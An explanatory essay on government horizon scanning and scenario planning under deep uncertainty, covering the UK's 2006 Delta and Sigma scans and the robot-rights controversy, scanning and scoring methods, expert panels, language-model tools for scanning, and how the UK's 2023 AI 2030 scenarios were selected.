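# Government planning for transformative technology under deep uncertainty: horizon scanning, scenarios and the refusal to predict dates

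## Government foresight and the British scans of 2006

Government foresight is organised work by public bodies on possible futures, meant to inform present decisions. Officials use it when a decision will still have effects after the knowledge behind it is out of date, as with a flood barrier, a power station or a law on a technology that engineers have not yet built. Practitioners usually say that they explore what could happen and do not predict what will, and they tend to decline to name the year in which a new technology will arrive. Some critics think an official cannot weigh a possibility without a stated probability, and others doubt that the exercises change decisions at all.

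*Futures and Foresight* (Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, 2009) traces foresight to the 1950s, when the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied it to military strategy and French planners applied it to land use. Shell and General Electric brought it into corporate planning in the 1960s. By 2009 most industrialised countries ran some kind of national foresight exercise, and several had modelled theirs on the British one.

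### Scanning, scenarios and forecasts

In December 2006 Japan gave its top prize for innovative robots to a machine that helps elderly or disabled people eat. This news introduced Beard's *Will robots have inalienable rights?* (2006), a report for the American radio programme Marketplace. Suppose a health ministry wants to know what such machines could mean for the care of old people.

Horizon scanning is a systematic search for early signs of threats, opportunities and emerging issues. A civil servant who reads about the Japanese prize and files it has recorded a signal of change, a single early piece of evidence that something may be changing. Practitioners call it a weak signal when the evidence is faint or ambiguous, as it is here, with one prize for one machine. By filing it, the civil servant has not made any forecast of how many old people robots will feed.

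A scenario is a coherent account of one possible future, which planners use to test their plans without predicting that it will happen. The ministry might write one about a country in 2040 where robots wash, lift and feed most frail people at home and hardly anyone still trains as a carer, and another in which a run of injuries drove the robots off the market in the 2020s. It would then ask how its present plan for training carers would fare in each.

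A forecast is a statement of what will happen, or how probable it is, by a stated date, such as a 30% chance that one care home in ten will use feeding robots by the end of 2015. When the date comes, someone can count the care homes and score the forecaster, which isn't possible with a scenario. Foresight is the name for the whole activity when it serves a present decision, in this case how many carers to train.

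People use these terms more loosely outside the textbooks. *Horizon Scanning in Government* (Habegger, 2009), a study for the Swiss civil protection office, found that people used "horizon scanning" both for the narrow search and for foresight as a whole. The Government Office for Science's *A brief guide to futures thinking and foresight* calls the general activity "futures" and uses "foresight" only for the tools.

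Scenarios and forecasts are also less distinct than their definitions suggest. Habegger reproduces the "futures cone", a diagram well known among futurists that sorts futures into the possible (anything imaginable, including what would need knowledge nobody has yet), the plausible, the probable and the preferable. He describes plausible futures as those with a reasonable probability of occurring, given the current understanding of how the world works. So a team that picks "plausible" scenarios has already made a rough judgement of likelihood, even if it never gives a number.

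### Deep uncertainty

Foresight practitioners usually defend their refusal to forecast by pointing to the kind of ignorance they face. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty. He used "risk" for cases in which people can measure the odds, either by reasoning, as with a fair die, or by counting past cases, as an insurer does with warehouse fires. He called a situation uncertain when it is too unlike past cases to be grouped with them, so that people can form an opinion about the odds but cannot measure them.

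Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes, three researchers at RAND, built on this in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). They define deep uncertainty as a situation in which people do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, at least one of three things: which model describes how the parts of the system affect each other, what probabilities to give the model's important quantities, and how to value the outcomes. The health ministry may face all three problems at once. It does not know whether cheap care robots would replace carers or let each carer look after more people. It has no record of earlier care robots from which to estimate probabilities. Its officials may disagree about whether an old man fed by a machine is better off because he keeps his independence or worse off because he eats alone.

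The definition is broader than Knight's because disagreement alone can create deep uncertainty. If two experts are each confident in their probabilities but the numbers are far apart, a ministry acting on their advice is still in deep uncertainty when it has no way to choose between them. More research will not always help, since part of the disagreement may be over values. The explorers and the forecasters disagree mostly about whether an official in this position should write down a probability anyway, and the definition leaves that question open.

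### The Horizon Scanning Centre

Britain had run a national Foresight programme since 1994, at first to set priorities for research. King (2003), in *Horizon Scanning Through Science*, counted 92 reports from the first two rounds, which worked through panels and task forces and occupied up to 40 officials and about 500 panel members. Habegger judged that the second round lacked focused aims and rigorous methods, and that readers struggled to find a coherent message in its reports. In 2002 the government cut the programme to a few projects at a time, on subjects such as flooding or cyber crime.

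Sir David King, a Cambridge chemist, was the government's chief scientific adviser in these years and the main sponsor of the work that followed. In the same 2003 talk, he used his office's work on the 2001 epidemic of foot-and-mouth, a livestock disease, as his example of reacting to events, and Foresight as his example of getting ahead of them. He also admitted in his summary that horizon scanning is difficult to test.

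In July 2004 the Treasury published a ten-year framework for science and innovation that called for a single centre of excellence in horizon scanning under the chief scientific adviser. The Horizon Scanning Centre began work that December, according to Habegger, though the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology dates it to 2005. It belonged to the Foresight Directorate of the Office of Science and Technology, which by 2006 had become the Office of Science and Innovation.

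The Centre's job was to bring long-term thinking into how the government set priorities, particularly on problems that cut across departments. Departments had to continue their own scanning, with advice and wider context from the Centre. A few years later, the Centre received only about £1 million of the Foresight programme's annual budget of roughly £3 million.

### The Delta Scan and the Sigma Scan

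The Centre paid outside organisations for two scans to supply that wider context, both extending about fifty years ahead. The Delta Scan covered science and technology, and the Sigma Scan covered all of public policy, including technology.

The Institute for the Future, a non-profit research group in the United States, produced the Delta Scan. According to the institute's *Science + Technology Outlook*, the British government commissioned it in 2005 as a comprehensive look at science and technology 10, 20 and 50 years out. Over eighteen months, the team reviewed existing science and technology forecasts, held ten workshops with eminent scientists in Britain and America, interviewed a few dozen experts, and put the results into a hypertext database. When the database opened to the public, visitors could read and comment on entries but could not edit or add them, as the institute's staff explained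 in *Welcome to the Delta Scan*. A description from the time of the launch, reproduced in *Foresight and horizon scanning* (2006), mentions more than 200 contributing experts, while Habegger later put the number at more than 250.

The Centre commissioned the Sigma Scan from Outsights, a management consultancy, and Ipsos MORI, an opinion research company. The commission began in March 2005, according to Ipsos MORI's undated brochure *Horizons*. The Sigma Scan was a "scan of scans", in which the compilers mostly gathered and condensed what other people had already written about the future. Their sources included think tanks, academic publications, corporate foresight units, government papers, charities, mainstream newspapers, alternative journals, blogs and futurists. Richard O'Brien of Outsights said that they began with authoritative evidence on existing trends and then added other material.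 This material included blogs and interviews with "leading thinkers", according to The Register's *Thinktank kicks off robotic civil rights debate*.

King gave examples of the topics in a talk seven months before publication. In the slides, *Anticipating Technological Change* (King, 2006), the Sigma topics include an isolationist Britain, a peak in oil production, the economic effects of ageing, and landfill sites reaching capacity. The Delta topics include materials for regenerative medicine, the growth of Brazil's technology sector, and a path from ink-jet printing to machines that let people make objects at home.

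Both scans went public on 20 December 2006, and the newspapers disagreed on their size. Steve Connor of the Independent, in *Science's crystal ball*, counted 246 papers, with 100 in the Delta Scan and 146 in the Sigma Scan. The Financial Times reported 270, and The Register repeated that figure. The lower count is probably right. Its breakdown adds up, and an Institute for the Future contributor who wrote about the launch on Boing Boing (2006) also gave 100 for Delta, while the figure of 270 had no breakdown.

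Each paper was short and followed a template that Habegger describes, with an abstract, a discussion of possible implications, early indicators to watch for, factors that would drive or inhibit the development, parallels from the past, and links to sources. The compilers added "issue markers" that roughly indicated an issue's likelihood, impact, severity, distribution and development time. They also labelled each paper by genre, such as weak signal, forecast, key driver, scenario or wildcard, so that readers knew what sort of scepticism to apply.

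"Forecast" was therefore one of the official genres in a collection that its sponsor presented as something other than prediction. Connor's summary of the contents includes many dates and rates: a lunar base by 2020 as a staging post for Mars, enough solar power beamed from the Moon to run the whole Earth by 2050, and energy demand growing at 2% a year for twenty years. Much of this is qualified with "could", but not all of it. It would be fair to say that the 2006 exercise explored widely and also contained many forecasts, some hedged, which nobody had combined into an overall view of what was likely.

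The collection outlasted the publicity. A public consultation called Sciencehorizons drew on both scans, according to Participedia. *Update to The Sigma Scan* (Diepeveen, Janta and colleagues, 2011) reports that RAND Europe updated a quarter of the Sigma papers.

### The paper on robot rights

Most newspapers picked out the Sigma paper "Robo-rights: Utopian dream or rise of the machines?". Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the University of the West of England in Bristol, read the original after seeing the press coverage and put its length at a little over 700 words (Winfield 2007, *The Rights of Robot*).

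The argument is a series of conditions, and the writers never claim that any of it will take place. If someone achieves artificial intelligence and it comes into wide use, or if robots become able to reproduce and improve themselves, then people may call for human rights to extend to robots. If that happens, duties may accompany the rights. If robots receive full rights, states will have to provide them with full social benefits. Winfield noticed that the paper also left unclear who would call for these rights, humans on the robots' behalf or the robots themselves. Its only link, to the American Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Robots, suggested that humans would.

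The paper became famous for its list of consequences. Robots would have a duty to vote, pay taxes and perhaps do compulsory military service. They would receive income support, housing and "robo-healthcare" to repair them over time, and could go to court if a state denied them these benefits. The writers foresaw spirited debate about how humans, animals and robots rank against each other, and new schools of thought that treat the human brain as a special type of computer, according to Network Computing's *Robots Will Get Same Rights As Humans* (2006). They thought robots could, with correct management, raise output and general prosperity, but Davoudi's Financial Times article *UK report says robots will have rights* (2006) adds that they expected robots' energy use and waste to harm the environment.

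Accounts conflict on how likely the compilers thought all this was. Winfield reports a rating of one star out of three for likelihood and a timescale of 21 to 50 or more years. Raphael Satter wrote for the Associated Press that the paper did not address the likelihood of such a robot and put the issue at least twenty years off. Both accounts are second-hand, but they can probably both be right. Habegger confirms that the scan papers carried markers for likelihood and development time, so one would expect this paper to have a star rating. Satter may have been describing the 700 words of text, which need not have discussed likelihood. The two accounts agree on timing, since "at least twenty years" is the lower end of Winfield's range.

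Even so, the rating was not very informative. Winfield wondered whether one star meant 33%. A three-star scale only ranks issues against each other, so one official could read a single star as one chance in three and another as one in a thousand. The timescale was also vague. It started in 2027, 21 years after 2006, and had no upper end, so only an arrival before 2027 could have proved it wrong.

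### "Not in the business of predicting"

"We're not in the business of predicting the future," King said in the statement that accompanied the release. He added that the government needed to explore the broadest range of possibilities so that it would be prepared in the long term. Although the scan looked fifty years ahead, he conceded to reporters that it was hard to see scientific developments beyond the next 10 or 15. He still thought there was reason to look further. Beard found the contractors "at pains to point out" that the robot study was not a prediction, and Julian Thompson of Ipsos MORI told him that the aim was a serious debate about the role of machines and where to draw the line with citizenship.

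Press coverage made the scan's conditional claim sound more definite than it was. The Financial Times headline said robots "will have rights", though Davoudi's article mostly used "may". Network Computing told readers, without the conditions, that robots would have the same rights as humans in about fifty years, then quoted the conditional sentence a few paragraphs later. The Register listed a campaign for robot rights as a policy problem for 2056, although the compilers had given an open-ended range rather than a single year.

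Roboticists disagreed about it. Henrik Christensen, who directed a robotics centre at the Georgia Institute of Technology, told Davoudi that conscious robots would want rights and probably ought to have them. He was also interested in a more immediate question, whether it would be acceptable to kick a robotic dog when it is wrong to kick a real one, because some people would not be able to tell them apart.

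Winfield thought the paper surreal and compared it to a script for the television cartoon *Futurama*. He considered the chance of robots having human rights within 20 to 50 years negligible, because robots in 2007 had roughly the intelligence of insects and were enormously far from human intelligence. He argued in *Rights for robots not in my lifetime* (2007) that more computing power would not close the gap, because researchers were "decades if not longer from understanding the architecture of intelligence". He did not rule out robot rights for ever. But he pointed out that two centuries after the rights of man won general recognition, many humans still lack them in practice, and he saw no reason why robots would have an easier time.

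Some of Winfield's reply addresses a claim the compilers had not made, at least going by his own summary. They had given one star to the possibility that people would *call* for robot rights, and he replied that robots would not *have* them. Campaigns for a right often run for generations and may never succeed, and a campaign for robot rights would need only humans who believe in the cause. His technical point does bear on the first condition in the chain, the arrival of artificial intelligence. If he was right about that, the later conditions hardly mattered for any policy of the time.

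He nonetheless helped to give the paper the debate that its sponsors had asked for. Walking with Robots, a network of researchers and science communicators to which he belonged, held a public event called "Rights for Robots" at the Dana Centre in London on 24 April 2007. According to *What will the next 50 years bring in robotics research?* (2007), the network started from the paper and went on to conscious robots, the licensing of robots and the testing of machines on which people's safety depends. Winfield spoke alongside Owen Holland, Tony Hirst and Murray Shanahan. The chair, Noel Sharkey of the University of Sheffield, said that some researchers expected robot consciousness in fifty years or more, while others considered it a fairy tale. He worried that robots might have to make decisions affecting people's lives much sooner, whether or not they were conscious.

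Lawyers made a similar complaint more sharply. *Autonomous Robots and the Law*, an article for SCL, a society of technology lawyers, objected that the government had asked about the future of robots in society and received a piece about robo-rights and pensions for robots. It argued that autonomous machines would instead raise the old questions of who pays and who is guilty when one of them harms a person.

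King would find this objection harder to answer than Winfield's. He could reply to someone who says robot rights are very unlikely that he never said otherwise, and that a few hundred words on a remote possibility take almost no effort. That does not answer the complaint that the compilers looked at robots and wrote up the wrong issue. Perhaps another of the 246 papers dealt with liability. But officials and ministers read only so much, so a team that declines to say what will happen still has to decide what is worth their attention.

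## How horizon scanning works

British officials who want to run a scan can follow the Government Office for Science's *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), a manual written mainly for civil servants new to this work. Other guides divide the work differently, but most scans go through roughly the same stages.

### From a question to a report

A scan starts with a question, which also determines what the scanners will ignore. The Government Office for Science gives the example of a team that could study the future of the car, of transport or of mobility. If it picks the car, it will probably miss changes in how people get around without one. A question can also be too broad. After a preliminary search on "natural resources and the environment", the US Forest Service narrowed its topic to "forests", according to Wintle, Kennicutt and Sutherland (2024) in *Scanning Horizons in Research, Policy and Practice*.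 A team also has to decide how far ahead to look, which places matter and who will use the results.

The Office suggests starting with no more than ten scanners from different backgrounds and having them read material their organisation normally doesn't, such as trade journals, foreign newspapers and researchers' social media accounts. Using a "scan of scans" like the Sigma Scan saves time, but the Office warns that it will inevitably be out of date. *Aligning Horizon Scanning Approaches with Differing Needs and Topics*, a guide for people who work on pollution policy, points out that geography, money and academic discipline all shape what researchers know about chemicals and waste. Even a broad search of their papers can therefore miss problems in poor countries.

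Each scanner writes roughly one page a week on a single development, explaining what it is, how it relates to the question and why it might matter. Ten people working for six weeks produce about sixty pages. Scanners also record the date, the source and a category, usually from PESTLE (political, economic, social, technological, legal and environmental). The team counts the entries in each category to check whether it is focusing on technology at the expense of everything else.

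The team then has to remove duplicates and check the evidence. For example, a scanner who filed the Financial Times and The Register as separate sources for the size of the 2006 scans would have counted one doubtful figure twice. The Office tells scanners to go back to the original material for reasons like this. Duplicates also arise when two people use different names for the same technology. The Government Office for Science's *helping government to understand the technologies of the future* (2025) describes a taxonomy that sorts more than 350 technologies into eight families, which should help with that. At this stage the team checks only whether the reported development happened, and assesses its importance later.

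Next, the team groups signals into issues. Amanatidou, Butter and colleagues (2012), in *On concepts and methods in horizon scanning*, say an emerging issue appears when several weak signals combine because their possible effects are linked. A prize for a feeding robot, a shortage of carers and a change in what insurers will cover might together make an issue about automated care, though none would alone. The team can sort the signals by PESTLE category, but the Office finds it is often more interesting to draw the themes from the entries themselves.

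The team then scores the issues, usually in a workshop, and picks perhaps four to eight for its report. It must explain what each one means for policy, including whether the organisation already understands the change and whether its plans allow for it. The Australian Department of Defence (2026) includes this step in its technology outlook. Its analysts scan for emerging technologies, work out how several might combine in a future use, and assess the military impact as far ahead as 2045.

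A team that scans continuously goes back to the beginning with better search terms and a list of issues to watch.

### Weak signals and false alarms

The idea of a weak signal comes from Igor Ansoff, a management theorist who wrote for large companies. As Amanatidou and colleagues report his definition, weak signals are warnings, events and developments still too incomplete to allow an accurate estimate of their impact or a full response. Ansoff thought a company shouldn't wait for the missing information, because by the time it arrives there may be no time left to act. He thought it should start with small steps, such as watching more closely or keeping an option open, and commit more as the signal gets stronger.

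The Government Office for Science notes that weak signals may start as background noise and form a pattern only when someone connects them with other information. Scanners therefore have to keep a lot of noise to avoid losing signals. Suppose 10,000 articles appear in a month and 20 of them are early signs of something important. With a loose filter, a team keeps 18 of the 20 and 5% of the rest, so it has to read about 517 articles, of which only one in 29 is useful. With a strict filter, it keeps 10 of the 20 and 0.2% of the rest. It then reads about 30 articles and a third of them are useful, but it misses ten signals instead of two.

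How strictly a team should filter articles depends on how the time wasted on irrelevant ones compares with the harm of missing a signal. A team can measure the wasted time quite easily, but it rarely learns what it missed, because nobody keeps a record of the articles it filtered out. This probably biases scanning teams towards strict filters, since the time saved is visible every month and the losses may not show up for years. The Office instead advises scanners to include ideas that seem irrelevant at first.

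Choosing a narrow set of sources has the same effect as a strict filter but is harder to correct. A team can loosen its filter and run the month's articles again, but it can't recover something from a journal nobody was reading.

### Exploratory and issue-centred scanning

Amanatidou and colleagues based their account on SESTI, a European Union project in which they tried two ways of scanning. In exploratory scanning, the analyst has no particular issue in mind and searches for a policy area, such as health care, together with very general words that tend to accompany change, such as "breakthrough", "crisis" or "unexpected". Experts pick out the promising results, and the team clusters them into possible issues.

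Issue-centred scanning starts from an issue somebody has already described. The analyst looks for a "primary signal", a document that gives a more or less complete account of a future development and why it calls for decisions now. The analyst then searches for secondary signals that support that account or count against it. The 2006 paper on robot rights could have served as a primary signal. An analyst would then have looked for campaigns, court cases and draft laws, and taken a long absence of these as evidence that the issue was fading.

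Amanatidou and colleagues liken the exploratory approach to generating a hypothesis and the issue-centred approach to evaluating one, and they regard the two as complementary. An organisation that only explores will collect possible new issues without learning which of them became important. If it only follows known issues, it depends on others to notice new ones.

The project also compared tools. Having experts search the internet and review the results worked well at every stage. Twitter was good for finding signals but poor for analysing them. Surveys were good for analysis but poor for finding signals, because experts tended to answer open questions with very general or very specific topics. A wiki failed because contributors preferred sending links to writing articles. These ratings are the team's judgements from a single project, and the internet has changed a good deal since 2012.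 The distinction between finding and analysing signals will probably last longer than the scores for particular websites.

### Scoring an AI issue

The template in the Government Office for Science's *Horizon Scanning* (2024) has space for a description, sources, keywords, the time horizon and the PESTLE category. It also has 1-to-5 scales for the potential scale of impact (small to large) and the certainty of outcome (low to high).

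Suppose an official in the summer of 2026 is scanning for developments in AI that could change the government's work. The government published a set of AI scenarios in June, and Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* lists the main findings. One is that AI could "cause serious, potentially even existential harms, without government intervention". The official scores this 5 for impact and 1 for certainty. Another is that a few large companies will continue to dominate the most advanced AI towards 2030, which the official scores 3 for impact and 4 for certainty. A third entry comes from *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026*, in which Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues (2026) think that very small machine-learning models could transform wildlife monitoring. The official scores this 2 for impact and 3 for certainty.

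The template has no formula for combining the scores. But many organisations multiply impact by likelihood in their risk registers, and an official in a hurry might do the same here.

| Entry | Impact | Certainty | Time horizon | Category | Impact × certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few companies dominate advanced AI | 3 | 4 | Next 5 years | Economic | 12 |
| Very small models change wildlife monitoring | 2 | 3 | Next 5 years | Environmental | 6 |
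| AI causes serious or existential harm | 5 | 1 | Next 5 years | Technological | 5 |

The possible catastrophe ranks last, below the wildlife monitors. It would also rank low in a longer list, because an issue with a certainty of 1 can score at most 5, and 15 of the 25 possible pairs of scores give a higher result. If the report has room for only eight of sixty issues, this one will almost certainly be left out.

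Multiplying a real probability by a real loss gives the expected loss. A 2% chance of losing £500 billion is an expected loss of £10 billion, while an 80% chance of losing £1 billion is an expected loss of £0.8 billion. The five-point scales can't preserve this difference, because the worst imaginable outcome can score only five times as high as the most trivial one.

The word "certainty" is also ambiguous. The government's scenario work also found that AI capabilities will continue to increase, and measurements support the trend. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* records that models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks half the time on average, up from about a tenth of the time in early 2024. An official who reads "certainty of outcome" as certainty that the technology will advance could reasonably enter a 4 and get a product of 20, which puts the issue at the top.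 A colleague who reads it as certainty that the harm will occur enters a 1, though the two may disagree only about what the term means.

A team following the Office's own advice would keep the issue. In its toolkit, the Office puts impact and likelihood on separate axes. It labels unlikely, high-impact events "medium to low risks" but still tells teams to cover them in their reports. In a later exercise, teams sort the forces behind change by importance and certainty. Those that are important and very uncertain become critical uncertainties, which teams use to build scenarios. Low certainty is therefore a reason to keep an important issue, and a team that had multiplied its scores would have discarded material it needed for the next stage.

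### Expert panels

Many scans rely on a panel of experts for both searching and scoring. The usual model is the Delphi survey, in which experts answer questions anonymously and see the group's answers between rounds. The Office recommends 12 to 16 people and three rounds over three to six months. William Sutherland, a conservation scientist at Cambridge, and his colleagues developed a shorter version that ends in a meeting. Wintle and colleagues describe how it works.

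About 25 experts search for issues on their own for several months. Each anonymously submits short summaries of two to five issues, chosen for novelty, plausibility and potential impact. A facilitator circulates the full list, and everyone scores the issues in private. The highest-scoring issues, perhaps twice as many as the final list will hold, go back to the panel. Each member investigates about five that they didn't propose, usually outside their own speciality, in the hope that they will have fewer preconceptions. The panel then meets to discuss the issues, still without knowing who suggested which, and everyone scores them again in private. In the 2026 scan by Sutherland and colleagues, 26 panellists began with 96 issues, discussed 35 and published 15.

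Separate submission stops the first or most senior speaker from setting the agenda. Private scoring after the discussion lets people change their minds without admitting it in front of colleagues. But averaging the scores can hide a disagreement worth knowing about. If three panellists consider an issue alarming and twenty think it is nonsense, it will drop off the list, even if those three are the only ones who understand it. Wintle and colleagues suggest measuring how much the scorers agree, and the Office advises teams not to write up only the highest-scoring issues.

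In *Identifying the Science and Technology Dimensions of Emerging Public Policy Issues*, Parker, Acland and colleagues (2014) used a version of this method for Britain, with government funding. They looked for issues likely to be challenging for relations between science, policy and the public over the following ten years.

| Stage | People invited | People who took part | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
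| Policy professionals suggest issues | 930 | 79 | 131 issues, merged into 100 |
| Scientists add relevant developments and score the issues | 352 | 25 | 648 developments |
| Workshop in Cambridge, March 2013 | 131 | 55 | 30 priority issues |

Before the workshop, the organisers calculated each issue's median score. At the workshop, small groups discussed the issues by subject, dropped most of the low-scoring ones and put forward their favourites. The full meeting then voted on the final thirty.

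More than nine in ten of the people invited to the first two stages did not reply. The 25 scientists supplied about 26 developments each, so a few busy contributors may have shaped the list heavily. The results include making custom goods with 3D printers, which was fairly new as a policy issue in 2013, but also the government's role in innovation and the resilience of the energy supply, which British officials had been worrying about for decades. Wintle and colleagues have also seen participants in other exercises drift towards important but well-known issues. They recommend asking each panellist whether they had heard of an issue before, so that the organisers can drop the familiar ones.

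*Trouble on the horizon*, a review of work on invasive species, argues that a survey of priority issues is not in itself horizon scanning. That seems a little harsh on Parker and colleagues, whose panel voted on which issues needed public debate, since old issues can need it too. But a minister would have been wrong to read the thirty issues as a list of surprises.

### Scanning with language models

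Panels are slow and can't read everything. Earlier software was of limited help. In the SESTI project, text-mining programs picked out phrases that occurred often, but anything that many people have already written about is no longer a weak signal.

The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), which does research for the British armed forces, has tried to get round this problem. The Government Analysis Function's *Innovative Horizon Scanning Identifies the Science and Technology of the Future* describes its system, which won a civil service award in 2025. The software groups millions of papers into 1,000 topics and 50,000 sub-topics, then looks for papers with only weak links to the others, since these may be the novel ones. It filters articles by date and more than 200 key phrases. Finally, language models assess the documents against criteria the team has written into the models'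 instructions.

Dstl's analysts previously reviewed up to 800 articles a month and could act on about 1% of them. The system now sorts more than 300,000 articles a month, and the analysts' hit rate has risen to as much as 40%. This is a large improvement, even allowing for the fact that 40% is a maximum and Dstl is reporting on its own work. The figures compare the same office before and after the change, rather than people and software searching the same articles. The hit rate measures only how much of the analysts' reading was useful. In the invented example above, the strict filter raised that share about tenfold but missed five times as many signals. Dstl may well have avoided this because its system starts from a far larger pool, but the published figures don't include what it missed.

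Other governments have also turned to AI for horizon scanning. National Research Council Canada's *Defence mechanism* describes how language models can extract keywords from scientific papers to help defence researchers track weak signals. The researchers rely on peer-reviewed work, which is more trustworthy but appears later because peer review can take months. The World Economic Forum and OECD's *AI in Strategic Foresight* (2025) reports that most foresight practitioners in its global survey already used AI in their work.

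Testing models directly against human scanners would be more informative than adoption figures. In *Comparing Large Language Models For Horizon Scanning*, O'Keefe and Marshall (2025) compared 25 models for a scanning unit, but with each other rather than with human scanners. The models differed on only six of the 32 features assessed. O'Keefe and Marshall also used language models to draft the list of features and carry out the assessment.

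Medical researchers have tested language models on a task closer to the scoring stage. In a pilot study in pathology, *How does AI perform compared to human expert panels*, models replaced a Delphi panel, and every model and setting produced more agreement than the human experts had. The researchers took this as a sign that such panels are feasible. It is more worrying for a horizon scan, because a panel can agree and still be wrong, and a lone dissenter may have noticed something the others missed. İyigün, Dünki and colleagues, in *Alignment Between Large Language Models and Consensus in Endoscopic Spinal Disc Surgery*, found that models ranked proposed reporting standards in roughly the same order as an international expert panel. But the models were so biased towards approval that they could not reliably separate the standards experts agreed on from the contested ones. A scanning team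 that let such a model decide what to keep would probably keep too much.

Models may also share some of text-mining's weakness. *Artificial Intelligence-Related Risks in Interventional Pulmonology* reports an exercise in which researchers asked five models to list the risks of AI in a branch of lung medicine. They treat the answers as hypotheses about what people were already discussing in the training data, and recommend the method as a cheap starting point for an expert panel, never a replacement for one. A model that is given this month's papers, as Dstl's is, is less exposed to this problem than one that relies on its training data.

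Some researchers still prefer expert panels to software. *A 2026 horizon scan for biodiversity conservation in South Africa* used fourteen professionals and a Delphi-style method. It argues that such panels help because experts know things that are not yet online and can spot an issue before anyone has settled on a keyword for it. For now, it is probably best for software to do the first reading and for people to make the choices. CSET's *Staying Current with Emerging Technology Trends* offers some support for this, reporting that past attempts to forecast technology generally did better when they combined quantitative analysis with human judgement.

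### Looking for issues that lack evidence

Officials are supposed to base policy on evidence, but horizon scanners look for issues before much evidence exists. Wintle and colleagues credit the futures researcher Wendy Schultz with pointing out this contradiction in 2006. Amanatidou and colleagues write that when scanners raise an issue early, officials are sceptical or ignore it because the evidence is thin. By the time enough evidence has built up for officials to accept the issue, it is no longer new and it may be too late to prevent harm.

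Officials can resolve part of the contradiction by asking for different evidence at different stages. A scanner should show that an event happened and that it could plausibly lead to something important. Demanding proof of the eventual impact makes little sense, since an issue with such proof wouldn't need a scan. Officials should then require stronger evidence as the proposed response becomes more expensive, which is roughly what Ansoff recommended to companies.

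Wintle and colleagues give an example from Australia, where the government uses a system that collects online reports of animal and plant diseases for experts to sort. The system picked up a report of oyster herpes virus at a British farm that had bought used equipment from a farm in France where the disease had struck. Further searching revealed that businesses closed by the disease were selling their equipment abroad. Australia then required all used aquaculture equipment to be decontaminated on arrival. It was plausible that the virus could reach Australia this way, though nobody had shown that it would, and cleaning the equipment costs far less than losing an oyster industry.

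Many technologies have no such cheap precaution. A weak signal can't justify a law restricting a new kind of AI, which may cost a great deal if the danger never appears, but it can justify a small study, a conversation with the companies or a date on which to look again. Even these have to compete for officials' time. Participants in the SESTI workshops rated some issues as very important but doubted that policy-makers would take them up, because the issues didn't fit the current agenda. They thought it would help to link a new issue to one that policy-makers were already following. This is good advice for getting policy-makers' attention, but a scanner who follows it too closely will report mostly what the department already knows.

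## How a few scenarios are chosen from a wide range

After a scan, a planning team has a list of critical uncertainties. It can't write a scenario for every combination of them, because officials won't read dozens of scenarios or test a plan against them all. The team therefore has to pick a few, and the department will probably give little thought to the rest.

### Crossing two uncertainties

The most common method is to keep only two critical uncertainties. The team draws them as crossing axes, with an extreme outcome at each end, and writes a scenario for each of the four quadrants. Peter Schwartz, a former head of scenario planning at Shell, spread this two-by-two method among companies with Global Business Network, the consultancy he co-founded.

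A health ministry deciding how many carers to train might build four scenarios by combining high or low prices for care robots with families' acceptance or refusal of them. If robots are cheap and families accept them, the ministry will have trained too many carers. If they are cheap but families refuse them, it may have too few carers and a stock of unused robots. If families want robots but many can't afford them, rich and poor would receive different care. If robots are expensive and unwanted, care continues much as it is.

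A workshop can produce a two-by-two scenario grid in a day, and everyone can remember how the four scenarios differ. But if five uncertainties matter and each has two outcomes, every quadrant contains eight different futures, one for each combination of the other three uncertainties. The writers describe one of the eight and may not notice that they have chosen it. There are also ten ways to pick two of the five uncertainties as axes, and each would give a different set of four scenarios.

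The method works best when the two axes are independent. If robots become cheap only because millions of families buy them, a world where they are cheap but unwanted is hard to explain. The team then either writes a strained story for that quadrant or leaves it out and has three scenarios.

### From 32 combinations to five

In 2023 a British team tried to keep more of the range. The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) describes how the team went from 27 uncertainties about advanced AI to five scenarios for 2030. The team consulted more than 70 experts from industry, universities and government, and worked quickly to feed its results into the AI Safety Summit in November 2023.

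The Office first grouped the 27 uncertainties into five broad ones: capability, access, safety, use and global cooperation. It then gave each one two extreme outcomes for 2030. At the low end of capability, for example, AI answers requests under human oversight. At the high end, it sets its own goals and improves itself. The Office admits that two outcomes per uncertainty is unrealistic, but it needed to simplify at this stage and put the detail back later.

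The grouping removed far more possibilities than any later step. Twenty-seven factors with two outcomes each have about 134 million combinations, while five have 32. But grouping factors means that they have to change together. The open end of the access axis combined more open-source models with lower computing requirements and an unconstrained supply of chips. The axis therefore couldn't represent a world with open models and scarce chips, though one of the final stories did include chip shortages.

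The team then used morphological analysis, which means listing every combination of outcomes for several factors and removing the combinations that contradict themselves. The astrophysicist Fritz Zwicky developed the method in the 1940s.

Five factors with two outcomes each give 32 combinations. The team tested each outcome against every outcome of the other factors. The factors form 10 pairs, and each pair has four possible pairings of outcomes, so the experts face 40 judgements. That is more than the number of combinations, so the pairwise approach doesn't save work at this size, but it makes each question easier. An expert can say whether AI could be both unsafe and widely used, but will struggle to judge five conditions at once.

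Ruling out one pairing removes a quarter of the 32 combinations, because the pairing fixes two factors and leaves the other three free, which accounts for 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations.

The team got down to 13, which means that it struck out 19. Its account of the method doesn't name the pairings it rejected, but four would have been enough. Suppose the experts had decided that:

- open access can't go with high global cooperation, because nobody can enforce an agreement on freely available models;
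- high cooperation can't go with poor safety, because cooperating governments would set standards;
- poor safety can't go with high use, because people avoid products they don't trust;
- high use can't go with low capability, because weak systems aren't worth buying.

Each rule removes eight combinations, but some combinations break more than one rule, so together the rules remove 19 and leave 13. The rules are invented, although the first two resemble what the experts told the Office. The experts thought high cooperation fitted best with controlled access, better safety and higher use. Four plausible opinions out of 40 can therefore rule out more than half the range.

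Finally, the experts voted on the 13 to help the team find five that were "sufficiently diverse and interesting". The Government Office for Science scored the results from 1 (low) to 5 (high):

| Scenario in the 2023 set | Capability | Access | Safety | Cooperation | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| AI "Wild West" | 3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 4 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
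| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
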